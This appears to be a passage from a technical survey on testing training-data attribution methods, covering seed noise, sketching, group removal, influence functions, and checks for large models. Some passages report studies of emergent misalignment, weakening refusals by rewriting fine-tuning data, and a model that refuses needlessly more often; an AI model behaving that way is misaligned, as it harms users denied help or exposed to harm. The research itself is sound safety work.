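A high LDS with a fixed seed is not evidence that the scores hold for other seeds. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and the lists of the top 5 per cent overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Within each run they tested, such scores could still predict the results of retraining almost perfectly.

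Patterns in the type of data did carry over. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall, and similarly common among the most harmful 5 per cent. A developer could learn from this which kinds of text the model is sensitive to, but not which individual texts to delete before retraining.

*Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how Wikipedia advocacy affects the values of language models, describes a similar problem. Its MAGIC scores depend on the order in which the model sees the documents, and pilot work suggested that scores from one seed contain noise that validation within the same run doesn't detect. The study therefore uses several seeds.

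Ilyas and Engstrom also propose averaging over seeds for anyone who wants to know the typical effect of data. If MAGIC predicted every run perfectly, the average of its predictions would equal the average readout. But a method can predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about every individual run.

But averaging can take many runs. If scores from different seeds have a correlation of 0.09, the top of Lee and colleagues' range, averaging over ten seeds gives a correlation of about 0.70 with the true average scores, and averaging over a hundred gives about 0.95. Each seed requires its own training run and a backward pass for every query. Near the bottom of the range, scores from different seeds would have almost nothing in common for averaging to recover.

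The disagreement between seeds matters less to someone investigating one deployed model, but they still need the records to repeat its training run exactly.

### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 query, this took about 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for further queries, whereas MAGIC, at 15 minutes per query, would take about 250 hours for 1,000 queries.

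A developer who only cares about total performance on a set of queries can add up the queries' losses and run one backward pass. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to estimate a separate score for each query. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. A few passes from such sums, called sketches, can therefore replace many individual passes.

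Suppose two training examples have unknown scores of (3, 1) for one query and (1, 3) for another. One backward pass for both queries returns the sum, (4, 4). The multiple of (4, 4) closest to either query's scores is (2, 2), so this is the estimate for both. The sketch captures only what the queries have in common. Another pass with a different combination of the queries would recover the difference between them.

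Finding the closest multiple requires some information about the unknown scores. Chen and colleagues get this information from a forward pass, which tracks the effect of a change in the data weights from the start of training to the end. One forward pass is enough for all the queries. They credit this step to Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026), which uses forward differentiation because that method needs little extra memory.

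The choice of combinations depends on the goal. One of their algorithms, MAGE, is designed to keep the total squared error of the scores low, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. The other, SPELL, weights every query equally, as LDS does. The difference matters because a quarter of the CIFAR-10 queries accounted for over 99 per cent of the sum of the squared scores. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1 per cent of the data removed.

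| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Separate passes for some of the queries | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Exact MAGIC scores, which take 500 passes, reached 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on TinyStories. Sketching with 50 passes therefore loses more than half of MAGIC's accuracy. A developer with 50 important queries would do better to use the 50 passes on those queries alone, which would give exact scores for each.

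Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC. In Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 test, the better of those two methods scored 0.25, and they took about as long per query as 20 to 100 of MAGIC's backward passes. SPELL scored 0.34 with 50 backward passes, which looks somewhat better for a similar amount of computation. However, the networks and training settings differed, and SPELL also needs a forward pass for each backward pass.

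## Removing the highest-ranked examples and whole groups

Developers who act on influence scores usually delete the highest-ranked examples all at once. Retraining on random subsets provides little evidence about the effect of doing this, because a random half of the data still contains about half of those examples. A targeted test removes them all together and retrains the model.

### The test and its controls

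The evaluator ranks the training examples by their influence on a query, removes the top k, retrains and measures the change in the readout, then does the same with k random examples. In the five-number example, 2 and 4 have the highest scores, and removing both raises the query loss by 31.1, from 9 to 40.1. The average rise over all ten pairs is 6.7. The top-ranked numbers therefore matter more than most, although the scores predicted a rise of only 12.

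This test is closer to practice than the linear datamodeling score, but evaluators can't reuse its retrained models because each new query, ranking method or value of k requires a different training set. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) tested 50 generated pictures with three values of k and three ranking methods, which required at least 450 training sets.

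Random removal is an easy control to beat, because any method that finds examples on the query's subject will probably beat it. Evaluators also need to remove the examples most similar to the query by a simpler measure, such as word overlap. If that changes the model as much as removing the highest-ranked examples does, the gradients and curvature have added nothing. The random examples should also match the selected ones in length, because deleting long documents removes more text.

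Each measured change includes seed noise, so the test needs several seeds. The scores are also noisy, so the highest-ranked examples tend to be ones whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose each score is the true effect plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation. The highest-ranked examples then have, on average, half the effect their scores indicate.

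Some of these errors may be specific to the queries used for the ranking. A developer who wants to change a general behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, needs the change to appear on new prompts too. The evaluator should therefore rank the data with one set of prompts and measure the result with another.

### Groups in logistic regression

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested whether summed influence scores predict the effect of removing a whole group. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar examples, some were random, and some had the highest or lowest influence on a test example. They then retrained a logistic regression without each group in turn.

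They had designed the groups to make the influence function as inaccurate as possible, but the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted effects were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. In the five-number example, the formula likewise understates the rise from removing 2 and 4 but overstates the fall from removing 20. A loss that curves upward rises faster and falls more slowly than a straight line.

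Much of the error comes from the Hessian. The influence function uses the curvature of the full training loss, but removing a group also removes its share of the curvature, so the remaining data hold the parameters in place less firmly. A Newton step allows for this:

parameter shift = (Hessian of the remaining data)⁻¹ × (sum of the removed examples' gradients)

The Hessian here is that of the summed loss, not the average. In the five-number example, the gradients for 2 and 4 add up to 10, and the Hessian is 5 before their removal and 3 afterwards. The influence function divides 10 by 5 and predicts that the mean rises by 2. The Newton step divides by 3 and gives 3.33, the exact change. On the real data sets, the Newton step was usually close to the retraining result even when the influence function was far off. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every group.

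Koh and colleagues also worked out what happens when a group consists of k copies of one example. In logistic regression, the Newton step changes the model's output on a test example by

(predicted change) / (1 − k × h)

where h is the leverage of one copy. Suppose h is 0.09. Removing one copy then has 1.1 times the predicted effect, and removing ten has 10 times the predicted effect. Two groups with the same summed score can therefore differ greatly in their real effects. The researchers built artificial data on which such differences weakened the correlation, and other data on which some predictions had the opposite sign to the Newton step. Nothing in the theory guarantees the high correlations that they found on real data.

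They also tested groups that arise naturally. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each group contained the pairs written by one paid contributor. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a contributor wrote did not predict their influence, although the most prolific wrote 35,000. The classifier chose the correct label out of three only 50.4 per cent of the time, so the result may not hold for better models.

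### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore part of the missing curvature. They calculate a Newton step for each example on its own and add up the steps for a group. In logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where

h = p × (1 − p) × (x × H⁻¹ × x)

Here x is the example's list of features, p is the model's predicted probability for it, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. This is the same leverage correction that makes single removals exact in linear regression, and it takes almost no extra computation.

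The researchers tested the method on five classification tasks involving photographs, emails and sound recordings. The models had 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples, and each test removed 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data. The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results in nearly every test, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. On a sixth data set, of film reviews, the two methods agreed when there were far more reviews than features. When they reduced the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates became much less accurate than the rescaled ones.

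These results suggest why Koh and colleagues found that estimated effects correlated highly with actual effects but were too small. If all the examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by roughly the same number, greater than 1, so the uncorrected scores rank groups correctly but understate their effects. When leverage varies, the uncorrected scores can also rank groups incorrectly. This happened on photographs of cats and dogs, where the corrected scores ranked the groups correctly.

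The rescaled scores are still additive, so they ignore the curvature that examples share. When 2 and 4 are removed, rescaling raises the predicted shift in the mean from 2 to 2.5, but the true shift is 3.33. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, it multiplies the prediction by 1.1, but the correct factor is 10.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step if different examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions. Near-copies don't meet this condition. In a simplified linear regression with n examples and d features, they expect good accuracy for groups much smaller than n/√d. For 9,600 photographs with 2,048 features, n/√d is about 212 photographs, or 2 per cent of the data, ignoring constant factors. All their experiments used logistic regression on fixed features, so the results don't show how well the correction works when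 a whole neural network is retrained.

### The images behind a generated picture

Georgiev and colleagues ran the targeted test on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They stopped image generation with 400 of the 1,000 noise-removal steps left and studied the range of images that could still result. They ranked the training images with a version of TRAK, removed the top 200, 500 or 1,000, and retrained the models.

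The retrained model then replaced the original for only 100 of the remaining steps. The researchers generated 5,000 pictures this way and measured how much they differed, as a set, from 5,000 pictures by the original model. For comparison, they removed the images most similar to the target, judged either by pixels or by CLIP, a network that compares images by content. They also measured the difference caused by retraining on all the data and subtracted it from their results, so ordinary variation between models can't explain the effects.

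For every value of k, removing the training images TRAK ranked highest changed the pictures more than removing the most similar images did. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity's linear datamodeling score was comparable to TRAK's at some steps.

In a second experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used the retrained models to generate whole pictures from the original starting noise. Two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise, so a large difference suggests that removing the training images changed the result. Across 60 pictures, removing the images selected with TRAK again had the largest effect. This is compatible with Dai and Gifford's finding that removing a single example from a large collection has little effect, because Georgiev and colleagues removed many images at once.

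### Filtering the data of language models

Quirke and colleagues applied the test to single tokens. They took a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers had filtered its training data to keep out dangerous biological knowledge, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly text that teaches such knowledge. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a set of biosecurity questions, then retrained without the 10 per cent of tokens that had helped most. Loss on these questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent.

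The ratio of about 21 is less informative than it looks because its denominator is close to zero. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, a rise of 0.062 lowers that probability by about 6 per cent on a typical question. Filtering therefore weakened the model's knowledge but probably left most of it in place. The researchers also appear to have used the same questions for scoring and testing, so the result may not extend to other questions. A more demanding control would have removed tokens that a biologist or a text classifier labelled dangerous.

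Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jaburi and colleagues that used a control of that kind. It studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A language model rated the misaligned model's responses, and the researchers used those ratings to trace the behaviour back to the fine-tuning data. Removing the data they identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, and sometimes more. WildGuard requires no attribution, so this comparison is more demanding than one with random removal.

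Heo and colleagues used targeted removal to compare ways of compressing gradients. For each method, they removed the top-ranked examples from GPT-2's fine-tuning data, retrained the model and measured perplexity, which rises with the average loss. Removing the examples chosen by their own method, EOGP, raised perplexity more than removing those chosen by the other methods. This agrees with their earlier comparison on random subsets.

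### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much weaker effects from removal. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples using EK-FAC and 300 prompts kept separate from the test prompts, then selected the 2.5 per cent scored as most helpful to abstention and the 2.5 per cent scored as most harmful.

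They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size. Every run used the same data order. Both interventions had unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and other weights did not produce a consistent pattern.

The researchers then kept the selected prompts and rewrote the responses. The models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were much larger and more lasting than those of rewriting random examples.

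They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's scores on two safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Intervention | Examples | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Most helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | Most helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 |
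| Rewritten to encourage refusal | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Most helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the most helpful examples weakened refusals slightly less than deleting random ones, when it should have weakened them more. Differences of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The random rows show how much of each effect comes from rewriting examples and how much comes from choosing them by influence. Rewriting random examples to discourage refusal lowered the WJB-Harmful score by 0.446, and choosing the examples by influence added only 0.012 to that. On HarmBench, choosing by influence doubled the effect, from 0.210 to 0.425. When the rewriting encouraged refusal, nearly all of the gain came from the selection. However, the model also refused needlessly more often, which lowered its score on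 XSTest, a test for such refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

The success of rewriting isn't evidence that the influence scores were accurate, because a score predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight with its existing response, and a new response has a different gradient. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores after rewriting responses as abstentions, the examples that had scored as harmful to abstention scored as helpful. The experiment shows that the ranking identifies prompts where changing the response has a large effect. This is useful to a developer who can rewrite the data, but it doesn't justify deleting it.

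Part of the ranking's value may come from finding prompts on the right subject. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model represented them as unanswerable. Rewriting these to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the examples ranked most influential. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many of their responses already declined to answer.

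Deletion had little effect in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, whereas removing a similar share of the data clearly lowered accuracy in the grammar experiment by Dai, Zhou and colleagues. But they trained small models from scratch on data that no longer contained the pattern itself. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that may already have learned to abstain in pretraining, or could learn to do so from the remaining 97.5 per cent of the examples. Deletion does little if the model can learn the same behaviour from other data, whereas rewriting a response trains the model to do the opposite.

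### Groups that can replace each other

The earlier example with A, B, C and D showed that substitutes can defeat additive scores. In the version in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, a model answers a query correctly if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. If z is 1 for a group that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the output is

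(1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)) × (1 − (1 − z₃)(1 − z₄))

| Groups removed | Output after retraining | Measured drop | Sum of the single-removal drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Perfect leave-one-out scores are zero for all four groups, but removing groups 1 and 2 together changes the output from 1 to 0. As the earlier example showed, no other set of fixed scores could correctly predict the effect of removing each pair either.

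Averaging over subsets gives the groups positive scores but doesn't solve the problem. Across all 16 subsets, the average output is 0.75 when a given group is present and 0.375 when it is absent, so each group gets a score of 0.375. The predicted drop for any pair is then 0.75. This is roughly right for groups 1 and 2, but removing groups 1 and 3 changes nothing, and an evaluator who removed that pair might conclude that neither group contributed. Removing whole clusters of similar examples, as Koh and colleagues did for some of their groups, makes this mistake less likely.

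Substitutes also make it hard to find the set of k examples whose removal would have the largest effect, which is the problem *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) addresses. If scores are additive, that set is the k highest-scored examples. Otherwise, the only certain method is to try every set of k, and 1,000 examples contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

Recalculating the scores after each deletion sometimes helps. In the five-number example, 20 and 8 have the lowest scores, and deleting both to reduce the query loss gives a loss of 1. Deleting only 20 gives a loss of 0. The mean is then 5, so the query gradient and all the new scores are zero, and a developer who recalculates at that point can see that it is time to stop. In the four-group example, recalculating after deleting group 1 would show that group 2 is important. But all the scores are zero at the start, so the developer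 has no reason to delete group 1 first.

### Predicting joint removals

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* also presents datamodels that can represent substitutes. One version predicts the readout as a sum of products:

Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ × zⱼ)

Each product r has one factor for every group j, and the numbers α and β come from a regression on retraining results. The rule in the four-group example involves all four groups at once, but it multiplies out to four such products. A second version, called a tensor train, links the groups in a chain.

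The researchers tested these datamodels on a task with 24 groups of training data. Each group taught a relation, such as adding 4 to a number, and the queries required applying several relations in a row. Some groups taught the same relation, so they could replace each other. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of 1,024 subsets, out of 16.8 million possible, and fitted the datamodels to the results. They then measured the datamodels' prediction error on unseen subsets and when every group that teaches one required relation is missing. The table shows a selection of the results, and lower is better in both columns.

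| Datamodel | Error on unseen subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs of groups | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With selected combinations of up to three groups | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The tensor train did best on both measures. Compared with the linear datamodel, the datamodel with selected combinations of up to three groups had less than half the error on unseen subsets but more than twice the error on joint removal. A method that predicts one kind of subset well can therefore fail badly when someone removes all the data from which a model learns a particular thing.

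The researchers built this task to contain substitutes, and additive scores did better on more ordinary data. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B on examples about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variance between unseen subsets, compared with 67 per cent for a single sum-of-products model. The results varied by 5 to 8 percentage points depending on the subsets used for fitting. On a news-classification task, simpler datamodels did better than the tensor versions across the full range of subset counts.

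## Tests for models too large to retrain

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through 160 billion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10²² operations. If each processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 1,000 processors need about 11 hours for one run. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 100 random halves of the data, with five seeds each, takes as much computation as 250 full runs, or about 111 days on the same processors.

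Recent models train on much more text. OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. One training run would take the 1,000 processors about a week, and the LDS test would take five years. The seed-noise correction of Vary and colleagues reduces the number of runs by a factor of two to five, so the test would still take one to two and a half years.

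Evaluators of large models therefore use tests that need less compute than retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, which is itself a local target. Other evaluators adjust the finished model, repeat only part of its training or train a smaller model.

### One extra training step

In the tail-patch test, Chang and colleagues start from the final checkpoint, take one training step on a single retrieved passage with the pretraining settings, and measure how much the probability of the query's answer changes. The score is the average change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each of 5,415 factual queries, such as completing "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA". The test takes about 54,000 steps on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, which requires less than a two-thousandth of the computation used to train the model.

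They ran the test on two pools of text: 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and C4, the web corpus of 365 million passages on which they had trained the model. BM25 is a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko is a text encoder that ranks them by similarity. The table gives the average change in the answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the passages | Wikipedia sentences | C4 |
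|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.41 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | −0.02 | – |
| Gradient product, lengths kept | – | +0.04 |
| Gradient product, lengths made equal | +0.71 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | +0.90 | +2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | +0.52 | – |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability more than twice as much as BM25's did, and more than sentences that state the fact. Most of its advantage on C4 comes from giving all the gradients the same length. Without this step, long, irrelevant passages with large gradients often rank highest. Chang and colleagues conclude that the step removes noise. It may also help because they trained with Adafactor, which in its standard form caps the size of each update and so makes a gradient's direction matter more than its length.

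The test favours methods like TrackStar. For a small step, the query's loss changes by roughly the step size times the product of the query gradient and the example gradient, after the training algorithm rescales the example gradient. TrackStar computes nearly the same product from the same final weights. Its high score is good evidence that compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers preserves the useful information, but it provides little evidence about the training run that produced those weights.

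### Adding an example and never having had it

An extra training step at the end can miss an example's influence, as it does in the earlier two-parameter model. That model fits its second example perfectly, so another step on that example changes nothing and the tail-patch score is zero. Without the example, though, b would have stayed at 0 instead of reaching 2. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with very common facts, which a language model learns early and which produce only small gradients at the final checkpoint.

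An extra training step can also overstate a passage's influence. If the corpus contains many near-copies of a passage that the model has not yet fitted perfectly, an extra step on one copy may raise the answer's probability, even though deleting that copy before training would change almost nothing.

The tail-patch test measures the benefit of further training on a text, so a passage can get a high score even if it wasn't in the training data. The Wikipedia sentences came from a collection of facts, not from C4, so the model may never have seen many of them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, similarly notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to show it next. A developer can use the tail-patch result directly to choose data for further training, but not to find out what caused a behaviour.

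*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the test that measures how much the query's likelihood changes but ignores the direction, on the reasoning that influential examples should raise or lower it more than others do. A method can then score well by finding text that makes the answer less likely, so the result doesn't show whether the method's scores have the right sign.

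### Repeating only the last stage

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the later stages use far less data than pretraining. An evaluator can save the checkpoint at the start of a late stage, change that stage's data, and rerun only that stage. Many language-model results so far, including those for MAGIC on Gemma-2B, come from this kind of retraining. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a fine-tuning run took only about 60 steps, so they could do 10,000 runs.

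Quirke and colleagues point out that attribution takes even less compute if one trains and scores an adapter, such as the small set of weights added by LoRA, because the compute depends on the adapter's size. The test then measures how the adapter depends on the data. Full fine-tuning might respond differently because it can change every weight.

Stage-by-stage retraining works best when the behaviour emerges during the stage being tested. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that emerged in the OLMo 2 models during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. The researchers ranked the pairs with several methods and either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their accepted and rejected labels. They then repeated DPO from the checkpoint saved just before that stage, with a comparison run on the unmodified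 data. Swapping the labels reverses the preference the model learns from a pair, so it should have a larger effect than removal, as rewriting did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

Removing data has had disappointing results for broader behaviours. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to change OLMo3's behaviour by filtering its fine-tuning data. The ranking methods included a classifier on the model's internal activations and a language model that read each document. Removing the top-ranked documents often worked less well than removing random ones. The rankings may have been poor, or the model may have learned the same behaviour from the remaining documents.

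Repeating only the last stage of training doesn't measure what earlier data contributed. Lee and colleagues pretrained two 86-million-parameter models, one on code and one on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. MAGIC's LDS for short stretches of the arithmetic phase was above 0.99 in both models. Its scores predicted the effects of the arithmetic data almost perfectly but didn't measure the effect of the pretraining data, which had caused the fivefold difference in problems solved.

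### Deleting a whole family of data

Lee and colleagues also compared scores with the results of removing larger groups. They started from the checkpoint where their 152-million-parameter model solved 17 of the 200 problems, and trained for eight passes through 25,600 new blocks of text. Each run left out 3,200 blocks, either from one family of data or at random, and they used three seeds for each condition. With random blocks missing, the trained model solved 148 problems.

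| Family deleted | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Arithmetic as program code | 139 |
| Arithmetic in words | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |

The four families ranked in the same order by damage as by how often they appeared among MAGIC's most helpful 5 per cent of blocks. The two orders would match by chance once in 24 attempts, so this is modest evidence. The size of the damage was harder to predict. Worked examples and single facts were both strongly over-represented among the helpful blocks, but deleting the worked examples reduced the number of problems solved by 148, while deleting the facts reduced it by 22. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so deleting them may have removed training in the format as well as the skill.

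Deleting web text instead raised the number of problems solved by 15. It also increased the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent, so the gain may not mean that web text was harmful.

### Carrying results up from small models

Another option is to retrain a small model many times and assume that the large model would respond in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption for language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on ten data sets, six each drawn from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and four picked by selection algorithms. For each of six test sets, they correlated the losses of the small models with those of the 760-million-parameter models across the ten training sets.

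The small and large models' losses were generally highly correlated, even for 57-million-parameter models trained with 175 times less computation than the largest ones. On some tests, the small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still predicted which training data would suit the large model, so a small model can help evaluate data for a skill it hasn't visibly acquired.

For the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest, the correlation was much lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. It also varied between individual questions. The losses of small and large models rose and fell together on the great majority of questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but less consistently on those in SQuAD. An average over a test set can hide this variation, which matters because attribution often concerns a single query.

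Each correlation is calculated from only ten training sets, and these differ far more than two versions of one corpus with and without a few thousand documents. Small and large models may both answer factual questions better when trained on Wikipedia than on another source, but differ in which articles matter. The largest model, with 760 million parameters, was also small by current standards. Training a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 110 times as much computation, if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model.

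Khaddaj and colleagues used small image classifiers to compute TRAK scores for individual examples, then checked the scores against retrained versions of the largest classifier. On ImageNet, scores from networks 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the largest network itself. The small difference is encouraging, but both values are low. The small networks may have reproduced only the part of the effect that TRAK captures. The researchers acknowledge that more accurate methods might behave differently.

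Choosing pretraining data was more demanding. The researchers used scores from small language models to select data for the 760-million-parameter model, and the benefit began to shrink when the small model used a quarter of the large model's computation.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about single examples. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the relevant fact when the model was larger, so the kind of text that matters may change with model size. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between scores from different seeds, even for models of the same size. At best, a small model can predict the large model's average response across runs.

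### Predicted and realised utility

In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained a small language model, with 50 million parameters, on different subsets of its pretraining data. The subsets came from a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text, and the training recipe was fixed. One pass through the whole pool takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations by the earlier rule of thumb, some 5,000 times fewer than Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model needed. The realised utility of a subset is the negative of the retrained model's loss on a target, such as a set of science questions. Min and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between predicted and realised utility across the subsets.

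Their method, GRASP, drops the assumption that the effects of examples add up. It starts from a lower limit on how much one combined step can improve performance on the target:

improvement ≥ η × Σ (query gradient × uᵢ) − (βη²/2) × ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

Example i contributes a step of −η × uᵢ to the weights, and β is an upper bound on how sharply the target's loss can curve. The first term is an ordinary additive score, and the second is a penalty that grows when many examples push the weights in the same direction.

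Suppose two examples each contribute 1 to the first term, each uᵢ has length 1, and η²β/2 is 0.2. If the examples are copies of each other, their combined length is 2 and the limit is 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. If their vectors are perpendicular, the squared length is 2 and the limit is 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. An additive score would be 2 for both pairs.

Min and colleagues can't calculate β for a real training run. They split the penalty into several parts and chose the weight of each part using separate development experiments. They also replaced the full updates with short summaries of the model's final layer. The table gives the average correlation on five sets of questions and the share of individual targets with a positive correlation.

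| Method | Average rank correlation | Share of targets with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.05 | 53% |
| TRAK | 0.12 | 59% |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 65% |
| GRASP | 0.36 | 92% |

Seed noise is unlikely to explain GRASP's lead. Across 30 subsets with three seeds, GRASP had a correlation of 0.41 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.24 for the best other method.

GRASP's lead comes from its penalty, since its additive part alone had a correlation of only 0.09, lower than TracIn's. Apart from its weight, the penalty depends only on the subset, not on the query. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising subsets that make better training data in general, rather than from identifying the examples behind a particular behaviour. This is more useful for choosing a training set than for tracing an error.

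The advantage also depends on how much of the pool each subset keeps. The table shows the correlations for the science questions.

| Share of data kept | BM25 | Additive part of GRASP | Full GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | −0.69 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Adding up the scores ranks the subsets roughly backwards when only a fifth of the data remains. With nearly all of the data, the penalty makes no difference. The values near the bottom of the table look unreliable, because BM25 falls to −0.69 at 95 per cent and returns almost to zero at 99 for no obvious reason.

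Min and colleagues also used GRASP to select training text for a 1-billion-parameter model, which they trained with a budget of 25 billion tokens. The loss on unseen web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 when the training text was chosen at random. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 32.0 to 34.0 per cent. All the accuracies they report are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably had 256 questions, and the gain would be five questions. They compared the final models but did not compare the predicted effects of different subsets with the measured ones, so the experiment doesn't extend the retraining check to models of that size.

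### Unlearning in place of retraining

A researcher can train an existing model to forget some documents instead of training a new model without them. This method, called unlearning, changes the trained model's weights to raise its loss on those documents while preserving its other abilities as much as possible. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning to check TrackStar scores for OLMo3-7B.

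The researchers first sampled 5.7 million documents from the training mix, covering 24 topics in 24 formats, and scored each document for four sets of multiple-choice questions. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. The researchers considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them within each combination of topic and format.

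The researchers made the base model forget the highest-scored documents within each topic. As a control, they did the same with random documents from that topic, which is a stricter comparison than random documents from the whole corpus. In each case, they trained a small LoRA adapter to do the forgetting, merged it into the model and measured the drop in accuracy. The description of the method gives the number of documents as 2,000, but the results refer to the top 200.

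Each set of questions had 72 comparisons, from 24 topics and three seeds. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the highest-scored documents.

| Questions | Median extra loss of accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
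| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

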